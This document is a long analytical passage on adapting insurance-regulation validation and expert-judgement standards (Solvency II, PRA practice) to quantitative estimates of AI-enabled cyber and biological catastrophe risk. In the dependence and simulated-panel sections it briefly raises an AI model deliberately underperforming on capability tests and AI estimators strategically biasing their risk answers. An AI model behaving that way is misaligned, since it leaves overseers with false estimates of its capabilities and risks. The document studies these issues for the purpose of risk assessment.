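The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason was a judgement that AI tools of that time would hinder skilled attackers. The other reason was an artefact of replacing human experts with a language model that simulated five cybersecurity specialists, which the researchers did for eight of the nine scenarios. The model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

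For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. For example, a baseline range of $1 million to $21 million with a most likely value of $2 million gives an average of $5 million. If the range with AI is $1 million to $3 million and the most likely value is unchanged, the average drops to $2 million. AI then appears to reduce the damage by 60%, although nobody has given a reason to expect less. Under Article 229, a supervisor would have grounds to reject a model whose results changed in this way.

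The data would also be hard to approve. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often conceal attacks, so little is known about how often each step succeeds. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people on which phishing depends. The largest increase in the study is therefore extrapolated from hacking tasks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions without further validation, but think the numbers can help set priorities. This would be a useful start, because Solvency II requires an internal model to rank risks. But the ranking needs the same kind of estimator, either people or a language model, for every scenario. In the one scenario that people also assessed, ransomware against small firms, their estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

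### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Murray and colleagues use such networks to combine the steps of an attack. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using the networks more broadly, to monitor how close the world is to a threshold.

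Their procedure breaks the wording of a threshold into measurable variables. For phishing, these include the credibility of the message, the attacker's profile, the rate at which defences detect attacks and the speed at which defenders adapt. Researchers draw arrows between the variables and fill in the probabilities from benchmarks, incident data, expert opinion and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI model misbehave). The output is the probability that the threshold variable is in a state such as "high" or "intolerable". When new evidence arrives, the network recalculates every probability.

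Two variables, message credibility and attack success, are enough to reproduce the illustrative cyber case. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time with a credible message and 1% of the time otherwise. If a quarter of messages are credible without AI, the success rate is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. If AI raises the credible share to half, the success rate becomes 3%.

Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If they know only that an attack with AI succeeded, they can infer an 83% probability that its message was credible (2.5% divided by 3%). They can also change one input at a time to see which AI ability or defence would change the result most. A supervisor could use this to decide which assumptions to question.

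Jackson and colleagues prefer this approach to qualitative labels and fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes) because it handles uncertainty and can be updated with new evidence. They concede that it greatly simplifies reality and that researchers would have to revise both the arrows and the probabilities regularly. Data may be missing, and security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports when doing so helps sell their products. The paper explains how to build a network but leaves its validation to future research.

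The network's output also has to be converted into the probability of a stated harm before anyone can compare it with a risk threshold. The sample threshold describes AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, or dramatically shifting the threat landscape. The network might give a 20% probability that this state is "intolerable", but it would need a final variable for deaths or dollars lost to give the probability of a particular harm.

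### Written scenarios and underwriters

The methods so far calculate the risk only of scenarios that someone has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those that "God alone knows", and proposes a process for moving events out of the last group.

In each round, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is to happen over a given period and how large the loss would be. The agency combines their figures with estimates for events that have actually occurred, publishes the result and starts a new story. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people then ride in those cars.

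The precedent is an exercise for insurers under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. It describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium, and specifies the street corner in Atlanta and the wind direction. Insurers estimate their losses from the attack but are not asked to estimate how likely it is. The exercise shows that insurers can estimate losses from an event that has never happened, but it is no evidence that they can estimate the event's probability, which an AI risk threshold needs.

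The paper supports its proposal with a mathematical model. If an imagined catastrophe occurs λ times a year and costs ξ on average, its expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate notices it with probability π, and so underestimates the loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. For a $1 billion event that occurs once every 100 years on average, the expected annual loss is $10 million. If π is 20%, the analyst underestimates it by an average of $8 million.

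This result depends heavily on the assumption that the underwriters' loss estimates, though noisy, are correct on average. If underwriters consistently overrate vivid stories, speculation could make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues do recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, and warn that people who have speculated at length may become overconfident about what remains unknown.

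A risk model must also specify which events each scenario represents. A bomb on one street corner at 11:00 on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening. If its probability were one in 10 million and there were 1,000 equally likely variants, the probability of the whole class would be about one in 10,000. The underwriters' estimate is therefore of little use until someone decides how many variants the scenario represents, and that decision could change the total a thousandfold.

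### Omitted scenarios

Insurers can come close to an exhaustive forecast because every event ends up as a change in one quantity, own funds. They can also detect omissions, since their accounts will eventually show losses that the model can't explain. AI developers have no equivalent annual accounts for catastrophes. The nearest substitute is probably a record of incidents and near misses, which developers could check for any that fit none of their scenarios.

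Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term, the probability that the harm occurs by a route nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, while accepting that they had not included every route. Their choice of scenarios also favours attacks that are already common, which they defend by arguing that novel scenarios are likely to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

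That defence is reasonable for expected losses from cybercrime but much weaker for a strict limit on catastrophe. Suppose the modelled routes have a combined probability of one in a million a year and the leak is one in 100,000. The true probability is then about eleven times the modelled one, and almost all of it is the leak, which the developer had to guess. To show that it meets a limit of one in a million a year, a developer has to argue that the routes it failed to imagine have a combined probability below that limit.

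Attacks that do not happen today cause a related difficulty. The researchers give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Someone therefore has to estimate the number of attempts with AI directly, without a baseline.

The most direct remedy is to repeat the speculation with new teams of writers, which could give the supervisor an equivalent of the insurers' quarterly check. The estimate's coverage is poor if their scenarios keep raising it noticeably. Ten rounds that add almost nothing would be some evidence of good coverage, although teams with similar backgrounds may all overlook the same things.

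### Dependence and common causes

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose an attack has two steps and attackers on average complete each of them 10% of the time. If the steps were independent, 1% of attacks would succeed. But suppose a tenth of the attackers are skilled and complete either step 82% of the time, while the others manage 2%. The averages are still 10%, yet 6.8% of attacks succeed, because most attackers who complete one step are skilled and therefore likely to complete the other.

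Murray and colleagues try to address this by asking for the probability of each step given success in the previous one, so the right answer for the second step in the example is 68%, not 10%. This is sound in principle, but it relies on the expert recognizing that success at one step reveals a lot about the attacker. Anterola and colleagues define their probabilities in the same way, but they neglect correlation between the stages in their calculation.

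The number of attempts and the success rate may also rise together, since easier attacks attract more attackers. Suppose there is an even chance of 100 attempts a year with 1% success and of 300 attempts a year with 3% success. Multiplying the average number of attempts (200) by the average success rate (2%) gives four successes a year. The correct average is five, because the first case produces one success and the second produces nine. Murray and colleagues leave the link between attempts and success rate out of their calculation.

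Flawed tests of AI ability could do more damage than either of these errors. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every input that depends on a benchmark may be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter in a network that included it. Adding more scenarios would not average the error away, because they would all share it.

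Common causes matter most when estimating harm in the worst years. Suppose ten risks each have a 1% annual chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected total is $100 million a year whether or not the risks are linked. If they are independent, all ten will practically never occur in the same year. If one failure triggers all of them, there is a 1% chance each year of $10 billion of harm.

An insurer would have to identify such a variable and justify its assumed effect empirically. A Bayesian network makes the variable easier to identify, since the common cause is drawn with arrows to everything it affects. But the diagram does not supply the probabilities, and for many AI risks there would be no data to justify them, so a supervisor that applied Article 234 literally would have to refuse any reduction for independence.

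### Safeguards that are assumed to work

An insurer's model can count the protection from reinsurance, which is insurance that an insurer buys for itself. Article 235 excludes this protection if the contract is not legally enforceable or does not clearly define the risk it transfers. If the cover is incomplete, or depends on a condition outside the insurer's control that could undermine it, the model must reflect the reduced protection.

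A developer's standing safeguards are roughly comparable. They include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and restricting who can use it. Murray and colleagues give no credit for these and assume attackers have full access to the model's abilities, because determined users could still get round the safeguards of leading models. They also leave out most of what defenders might do in response to AI, which could make their estimates too high. Giving a safeguard no credit until the developer has shown that it works seems the right starting point for a supervisor.

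Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for access through a company's public service, less than 1 for restricted access and possibly more than 1 for open weights, the files that let anyone run, copy and modify a model. But a single factor can't represent a safeguard that works well for months and then fails completely.

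Suppose safeguards cut the $10 million of extra harm to $1 million while they work, but in one year out of ten someone publishes a way round them on 1 January. If the developer never fixes the problem, the expected harm is 0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $10 million = $1.9 million. If it restores the safeguards within a month, the expected harm falls to about $1.1 million. The developer's speed of response is therefore an important input, and the kind of assumption Article 236 covers.

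Applied to AI, the article would require a developer to compare its assumed response with its record. A developer that took six weeks to fix earlier failures could not assume one week without evidence that something had changed. It would also have to state when it could not act. For example, a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded or stolen the weights. If a developer has never withdrawn a profitable model, its plan to do so should count for little until the developer shows that it would follow through.

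Written scenarios could help test these plans. *Dark Speculation* requires one type of story to include a point where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the catastrophe. A supervisor could ask the developer who would take that action, how they would learn it was needed, and how long they would have to act.

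## Making and recording expert judgements

Every risk model depends on choices that the data do not settle, such as how many attackers would use a new tool or which of two plausible formulas fits better. Insurers call these choices expert judgements. Solvency II lets an insurer rely on these judgements if the insurer records them in enough detail for someone else to dispute.

### What an insurer has to write down

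Under Article 230 of the European Commission's 2015 regulation, an assumption is realistic only if the insurer can justify it. The justification must cover how much the assumption matters, how uncertain it is and why the insurer rejected the relevant alternatives. The insurer must also keep a written explanation of how it sets assumptions and be able to identify the circumstances in which the assumption would be false.

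The last condition would be the hardest for an AI developer to meet (this and the other applications to AI below are inferences unless a source is named). A decade without the event is little evidence that a very small probability is right, so the developer would have to tie the condition to something observable sooner. For example, it might assume that novices can't complete a particular laboratory step even with its AI model's help, and state what success rate in a supervised trial would prove this wrong.

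Under Article 243, the documents as a whole must let an independent, knowledgeable person understand how the model works and judge whether it complies with the rules. Together with the inputs, they must be enough to reproduce the model's results. For a panel of experts, this would mean keeping every individual answer as well as the average. Documents about biological weapons could help an attacker, but the article does not require publication. A developer could show them only to vetted reviewers, though fewer people could then spot mistakes.

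Article 244 lists 16 items that the documents must contain. These include the information behind the choice of assumptions, the criteria for judging whether that choice is appropriate, and its limitations. An insurer that uses an outside company's model or data must explain why it preferred them and which alternatives it considered.

Under Article 245, the insurer must also record when its model does not work well. It must consider the risks that the model omits, gaps in the data, the sensitivity of the results to key assumptions, and weaknesses in its computer systems and governance. The record gives the supervisor an obvious starting point for questions. An AI developer's record would have to include the possibility that its tests miss some of what an AI model can do.

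### Who decides and who signs

EIOPA, the EU authority that writes guidelines for national insurance supervisors, sets out the procedure in more detail in its *Guidelines on the use of internal models* (2014). A supervisor that does not follow the guidelines has to give its reasons. Under them, the effort put into an expert judgement depends on the assumption's materiality, meaning how much it affects the results, including in extreme losses. More material assumptions need approval from more senior people, and the most material go to the board.

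The record of an expert judgement has to name the experts, the intended use and the period for which the assumption is valid. Someone with independent expertise reviews the choice. Afterwards the insurer tracks how its material assumptions change with new information, and explains any difference between them and what happened. It must also document the circumstances that would make an assumption false and keep watching for them.

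EIOPA also wants a formal feedback process between the people who supply a judgement and the people who use it, to prevent misunderstandings. In two of the AI studies described below, for example, some estimators answered a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

Ashcroft and colleagues' *Expert judgement* (2016), a paper in the *British Actuarial Journal*, proposes a practical process for making expert judgements. It notes that actuaries have often made judgements without much transparency, even when the effect on the results was very large. Their presentation slides, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Expert Judgement* (2015), divide the process into five stages: a preliminary assessment, defining the problem, eliciting expertise, making the decision and monitoring it. The slides also separate the experts from the decision-makers. An AI developer would need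 the same separation, because the manager who wants to release a model should not also choose the number that permits its release.

One tool in the slides is the plausible range. An expert gives a central estimate and a range around it, and an analyst runs both ends of the range through the model. The gap between the two results is the impact range, which shows how much the judgement affects the model's output.

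In the earlier illustrative case, 3% of 200 attacks a year succeed and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $30 million. If the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%, the harm is between $20 million and $50 million, an impact range of $30 million. If the cost per successful attack could be $4 million to $6 million, the impact range is only $12 million. The success rate therefore deserves more of the experts' time.

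The slides add the impact ranges together to estimate the total uncertainty. This works reasonably well when the ranges are narrow, as they are here, but it would mislead in many AI estimates. If an estimate multiplies three probabilities, and each could be ten times its central estimate, the separate impact ranges add up to 27 times the central result, but the three errors together could raise the result a thousandfold.

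None of this ensures that the judgement is good, because a developer could complete every field of a form with poor reasons. A later working paper from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries aimed to highlight how widely the quality of judgements varies in actuarial work.

### The PRA's yardstick for longevity

The PRA made and published a difficult judgement of its own when it calculated yardsticks to compare with insurers' results. Sam Woods, then in charge of insurance supervision at the PRA, explained the yardsticks in a 2015 letter to firms. The letter describes practice in 2015, and the PRA archived it later that year.

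One yardstick concerns annuities, which pay customers an income until they die. An insurer that sells them loses money if people live longer than it expected. Death rates change slowly, but a forecast of future death rates can change abruptly, and the PRA needed the size of a one-in-200 change in the forecast within a year. Woods (2016), in *Reflections on the 2015 Solvency II internal model approval process*, sets out the calculation, which amounts to six steps:

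1. The PRA took national mortality data and chose one model from each of four widely used families: Lee–Carter, p-spline, age-period-cohort and Cairns–Blake–Dowd. It excluded models that treat each cause of death separately, partly because the correlations between causes are hard to measure and may not last.
2. It ran each model to get a median forecast. The forecasts differed widely, so the PRA used judgement to choose a reasonable range. For example, it expected the rapid gains between the ages of 50 and 80 to slow down. Those gains came mainly from fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease, and cancer, which was replacing it as the leading cause of death at those ages, is harder to treat because it is many diseases.
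3. It divided the possible change in the forecast into two parts. Data risk is the effect of one more year of mortality data. Event risk is the effect of news that the data do not contain, such as a medical breakthrough.
4. For data risk, it simulated an extra year of data, fitted the models again and recorded how far the median forecast moved. It repeated this many times and took the 99.5th percentile of the changes. All four models gave similar answers.
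5. For event risk, it found no statistically robust method. It used the differences between the four median forecasts from step 2 instead.
6. It compared the result with past revisions of longevity forecasts, then fitted a lognormal curve through the median and the 99.5th percentile. This curve has a long upper tail and can't fall below zero.

The fifth step uses the gap between today's models to estimate how far a shock such as a medical breakthrough would move forecasts. The PRA justified this by arguing that a one-in-200 shock would probably make insurers switch to a different model. Insurers had switched models after the discovery of the cohort effect, an unusually fast fall in death rates among people born in certain years.

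The PRA's main historical check of its yardstick used projections published in about 2001 by the Continuous Mortality Investigation, a British actuarial research body. These implied much greater improvements in longevity than insurers had assumed. The PRA considered this the kind of extreme event that an internal model should capture, and the yardstick gave a broadly similar impact. The PRA also found the yardstick consistent with other revisions over the previous 60 years.

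### What disagreement between models can justify

This is very good record-keeping, because anyone who disagrees with the judgement can see exactly where they differ. The PRA admitted that it had no robust method, gave a reason for its substitute and tested the result. Woods also concedes that the substitute may include some model risk (the risk that a model is wrong) and that insurers could reasonably use other approaches.

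The historical check is weaker evidence that the yardstick is at the one-in-200 level. Suppose the 2001 revision was the only one of its size in 60 years. If such revisions have a 1-in-200 chance each year, the probability of seeing exactly one in 60 years is about 22%. If they have a 1-in-60 chance, it is about 37%. The history fits both rates almost equally well, although the second is more than three times as high.

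The PRA also used the cohort effect both to justify the method and to test it. One of the four model families, age-period-cohort, is designed to represent that effect. Part of the disagreement between the models may therefore reflect the 2001 revision, which would make the match weaker evidence for the method.

The choice of models also affects the estimate of event risk. If four models all miss the same risk, their results will be similar and event risk will look small. The PRA excluded models that treat causes of death separately, the ones that could have shown the effect of a cure for a particular disease.

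For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends building several risk models and comparing them. If they agree, confidence in the estimate rises, and if they differ, the difference shows which assumptions matter most. Two models may disagree about the amount of harm but rank possible safeguards in the same order, which is enough to decide what to fix first. However, according to the paper, a supervisor may need cautious, upper-bound estimates to enforce a risk threshold.

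The longevity case supports adding a margin for disagreement between models. If three risk models estimate the annual probability of a catastrophe at one in a million, one in 200,000 and one in 50,000, a supervisor could require the developer to compare the highest estimate with the limit. The true probability could still be higher, because models that rely on the same benchmarks can all be wrong in the same way, and AI has no equivalent of the 2001 revision to test the estimate against. The supervisor should choose the models, as the PRA did, because a developer could reduce the margin by picking three that are nearly the same.

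### Asking experts about AI

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to estimate a single input, the probability that a criminal group succeeds in creating and installing malware after using phishing to get into a large company. Professional forecasters had earlier put this probability at 25% for a group without AI.

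The researchers showed the experts five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed that the group had a language model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five to discuss their answers and two and a half to revise them.

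The experts estimated that language models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Seven of the 20 people invited answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts' responses after learning that the two had misread the question.

The answers also depended heavily on which experts were in the group. The experts worked in two groups, and Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculate in *Scalable Delphi* that the groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. This is more than the 5 to 10 points by which AI was thought to have raised the probability.

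The later study of nine cyber scenarios took more care, though it used human estimators for only one of them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, in a process that takes weeks or months. The study used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's reasons and then answer again. The discussion between rounds is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, not to produce agreement. For each input, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. Murray and colleagues chose this four-part format because it reduces overconfidence.

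The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they probably should if they know their peers disagree with them. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts evidently adjusted for disagreement much better than others.

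This test measures only consistency, so all nine experts could still be far from the truth. Experts are calibrated if the ranges they give with 90% confidence contain the true value about 90% of the time. Neither study could check calibration, because nobody knows the true values.

Professional forecasters might be better calibrated, since they get feedback on questions about real events. The experts at the workshop that led to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that good forecasters could match specialists on some tasks. They left open whether a forecaster can judge how much an AI ability helps with one technical step of an attack. They considered specialists who also understand AI the best source, but there are very few of them.

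### Asking language models

Panels of human experts are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz report that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years. They propose replacing the panel with a language model that simulates five experts with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert gives an estimate and a written reason, and can revise the estimate after seeing a summary of the others' arguments.

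The calibration test used the known success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. The simulated experts saw all the results except one and had to predict the missing one. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

This result is better than one might expect, but it only weakly supports estimates of catastrophic risk. The experts' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Risk estimates for a new frontier model would often require this kind of extrapolation. A panel that can predict a 40% success rate may still be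 very poor at distinguishing a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

Written reasons exposed a mistake when Lorenz and Fritz repeated the human ransomware study with simulated experts. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The researchers found the mistake by reading the reasons; from the averages alone, it would have looked like a real disagreement about ransoms. After they clarified the question and ran the panel again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

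Five simulated experts do not provide five independent opinions. After discussion, estimates from different experts simulated by the same language model differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same expert simulated by two different language models differed by 4.4. A supervisor who accepts such a panel should require several unrelated language models and examine the spread of the pre-discussion estimates, which Lorenz and Fritz consider the better guide to uncertainty.

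In the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues' simulated experts gave probabilities that were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. That the simulated estimates of quantities were lower still matters to a supervisor, because a developer would have a reason to prefer the cheaper and lower estimate.

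There is also a problem of circularity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that the estimator belongs to the same class of system as the one being assessed, and that more capable systems might bias their answers strategically. Insurance law gives a further reason for caution, because an insurer that uses someone else's model must show that it understands the model in detail, including its limitations, and nobody can yet do this for a language model. Simulated panels therefore seem suitable for checking human estimates and finding badly worded questions, but not as the only basis for a material input.

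### Combining the answers

Someone must also decide how to combine the experts' answers. Suppose three experts put the annual probability of an attack at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The mean is about 1 in 3,000 and the median is 1 in 100,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the developer fails if the mean is used but passes if the median is used.

The mean is the better choice in this case because, if each expert is equally likely to be right, the overall probability of an attack is the mean of their three estimates. Murray and colleagues do something equivalent by basing each run of their simulation on one randomly chosen expert. However, the most worried expert determines almost the entire result, so that expert's reasons need the closest examination. In any case, the developer should choose the rule for combining estimates before any expert answers, and include it in the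 record.

### A sample record

The record below shows what these requirements might produce for the malware estimate. The experts' answers and workshop details come from the published studies. The central value, dates, sign-offs and tests that would disprove the assumption are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A criminal group that has entered a large company's network by phishing has a 50% chance of creating and installing working malware, if it has full use of an AI model that can solve the hardest of the five Cybench puzzles. |
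| Plausible range | 40% to 65%. Without AI, the figure is 25%. |
| Intended use | One step in the estimate of expected harm from attacks on large companies. |
| Effect on the result | With all other inputs unchanged, AI doubles the expected harm. The multiple is 1.6 at the bottom of the range and 2.6 at the top. |
| Experts | Seven cybersecurity specialists answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' responses because of a misreading. |
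| Information | Descriptions of five puzzles. No trial of people building malware with the AI model. |
| Reasons | Several experts saw the two hardest puzzles as a different level of complexity, and thought that a model able to solve them could help an attacker significantly. |
| Rejected alternatives | The AI model's own score on Cybench, because puzzles are not defended networks. A simulated panel, because its ranges are too narrow (kept as a check). |
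| Uncertainty | The two groups of experts differed by 16.6 points on average. Nobody has tested the experts' calibration. |
| False if | In a supervised trial of at least 100 realistic attempts, skilled teams using the AI model succeed less than 40% or more than 65% of the time. |
| Does not apply to | State attackers, small companies, or attacks that begin in another way. |
| Valid until | Six months after approval, or until an AI model solves harder puzzles than the experts saw, if that is sooner. |
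| Approval | Prepared by the risk team, reviewed by an outside specialist and approved by the board as a material assumption. |

The record has every entry that Article 230 requires, but a supervisor could still reasonably reject the number. The experts had a few minutes per puzzle and were inferring the success of real attacks from tasks that only resemble them. The estimate might be good enough for deciding which step of an attack to study next but far too uncertain to show that a developer meets a strict limit.

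The "false if" entry may be the most valuable because it describes an experiment the developer could run. A hundred supervised attempts would cost more than a two-hour workshop, but they would replace much of the judgement with a measurement. If a developer relied on this assumption year after year without running the trial, the supervisor would have good reason to ask why.

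## Validating a model of events that have rarely or never happened

An insurer must validate its model as well as document it, because a well-documented estimate can still be wrong. Validation is difficult because the model's most important output is the size of a loss that the insurer has probably never suffered. It would be even harder for AI developers, because their limits would concern much rarer events.

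### Five tests of an insurer's model

The PRA's *Solvency II* (2024), which sets out what the British supervisor expects from insurers, treats justifying a model and validating it as separate tasks. An insurer justifies a model by arguing that its methods and assumptions are reasonable, and validates it through regular, independent checks of how it performs over time. Articles 240 to 242 of the European Commission's 2015 regulation contain five main tests.

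At least once a year, the insurer compares the model's results and key assumptions with experience, and finds the reason for any significant difference. This works well for losses that happen often. Suppose a model gives a 10% annual chance of storm losses above €30 million (an illustrative figure). In 20 years there should be about two such losses. If there were six, the model would probably be wrong, because the chance of six or more would be only about 1% if it were right. However, a model that is right about one-in-ten losses can still be wrong about one-in-200 losses.

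Profit and loss attribution divides the year's actual result among the risks in the model. The insurer defines the categories, including one for risks outside the model, and applies them consistently from year to year. For example, an insurer that loses €60 million might attribute €25 million to storms and €15 million to falling share prices. It would then have to explain the other €20 million, and might discover that customers had claimed for damage by hackers under ordinary property policies. This test can reveal a risk that the insurer forgot to model, but only after it has caused a loss.

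A sensitivity test changes one assumption at a time. In the earlier standard-formula example, raising the correlation between the two modules from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the total from about €129 million to €140 million. When an assumption has a significant effect, the insurer must explain the reason for the effect and how it takes the effect into account in its decisions. The test shows which assumptions affect the result most, but not whether they are true.

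To test stability, the insurer runs the model again with the same inputs. In 100,000 simulated years, about 500 should have losses above the true one-in-200 level, and that count typically varies by about 22 by chance. This is a small error, but a simulation of the same length could not reliably estimate the probability of a much rarer event. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million a year, about 90% of runs would contain no catastrophe. Most of the others would contain exactly one, which gives an estimate ten times too high.

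The fifth test is a reverse stress test, which starts with the insurer's failure and works back to the most probable events that could cause it. An ordinary stress test starts with an event, such as a crash in share prices, and calculates the loss. For example, an insurer with own funds of €200 million might fail because of one enormous storm, or because it loses €120 million to a storm and €80 million on investments in the same year. If the model gives the combination almost no probability, validators can ask whether a large enough storm would itself make markets fall.

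Britain has since dropped profit and loss attribution. The PRA's *Solvency Capital Requirement* rules instead require an annual analysis of change, in which the insurer explains, with evidence, why its SCR differs from the previous year's. According to the consultancy PwC, the PRA considered this a more efficient way to understand changes in the SCR, and closer to what insurers already do. But the analysis compares the model's output with its output from the previous year, so a risk that the model omits in both years has no effect on the comparison. British insurers still have to test their results against experience, which may reveal the omission.

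### What ten quiet years prove

Suppose an insurer has not had a loss larger than its SCR in ten years. The probability of such a record is 95% (0.995¹⁰) if the model is right that the chance of such a loss is 1 in 200 a year, and still 82% (0.98¹⁰) if the model is badly wrong and the true chance is 1 in 50. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be only 54% confident in the lower one.

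Stronger evidence takes far longer to gather. To reject an annual breach rate of p or higher at 95% confidence, the insurer needs n years without a breach, where (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is roughly 3/p years when p is small.

| Annual rate to reject | Event-free years needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | About 150 |
| 1 in 200 | About 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

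Pooling the records of several firms helps less when a single event could affect them all. Sixty insurers with ten years of records each have 600 years of experience combined, but those years are not independent, because a market crash could hit all sixty at once. Similarly, five AI developers observing the same ten years have only ten years of evidence about a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

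The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days. A year without an incident might therefore cover three different AI models, each with its own abilities and safeguards.

Experience can refute an estimate much faster than it can confirm one. The probability of at least one breach in ten years is 5% if the annual rate is 1 in 200 and 18% if it is 1 in 50, so a breach favours the higher rate by almost four to one. A single AI catastrophe would all but refute an estimate of one in a million a year, but the purpose of the estimate is to prevent such a catastrophe.

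### Faster evidence about AI

Although an AI developer can't test the final probability against experience, it can test many things that the probability depends on. (The AI versions of insurance tests described here are inferences.)

Near misses are more common than catastrophes. Suppose a risk model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year and assumes that one near miss in 1,000 ends in catastrophe. Near misses should then occur about once every ten years, and the chance of three in one year would be about 1 in 6,500. If the developer records that many, either the estimated chance of catastrophe is too low or near misses are less dangerous than the model assumes.

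An absence of near misses is harder to interpret, because the developer may have failed to notice them. The developer could check by having testers imitate attackers without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff catch 30 of the testers' 50 attempts, the number of real attempts is probably about two-thirds higher than the number they recorded.

Checking incidents against the scenarios in the risk model, as suggested earlier, is the AI version of profit and loss attribution. Suppose a developer expected 50 serious attempts at misuse in a quarter but found 80, of which 25 fit none of the model's scenarios. The model would need revision even if no attempt had caused harm.

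A developer could also use the British analysis of change. If its risk estimate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 40,000 a year, it might attribute the 2.5-fold increase to a more capable model (× 2.5), twice as many users (× 2) and better safeguards (× 0.5). If part of the change came from a new calculation method that cut the estimate by 80%, validators would know to examine that method first.

Developers can check predictions about capability within weeks. Before testing a new AI model, the developer would record a predicted range for each benchmark score and for the results of trials with people. If it is 90% confident in each of 50 independent ranges, about 45 should contain the true result. If only 35 do, the forecasters are clearly overconfident, because the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000 if their 90% confidence were justified. Supervisors should then give less weight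 to the same forecasters' ranges for anything that can't be tested.

For a reverse stress test, the developer would start with a breach of its own limit, such as an attack that killed 1,000 people and that its AI model made possible, and work backward to the routes that could lead there. Thieves might copy the weights, or a safeguard might fail for six weeks before anyone noticed. Validators could then check whether the risk model includes each route and whether the probability it assigns is consistent with the developer's security tests and repair record. This test is probably the easiest to borrow from insurance because it needs no history of catastrophes, though someone still has to judge which routes are most probable.

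### A laboratory trial of one input

The best example of testing an input is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether language models help novices do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

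The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

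Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than 2.5.

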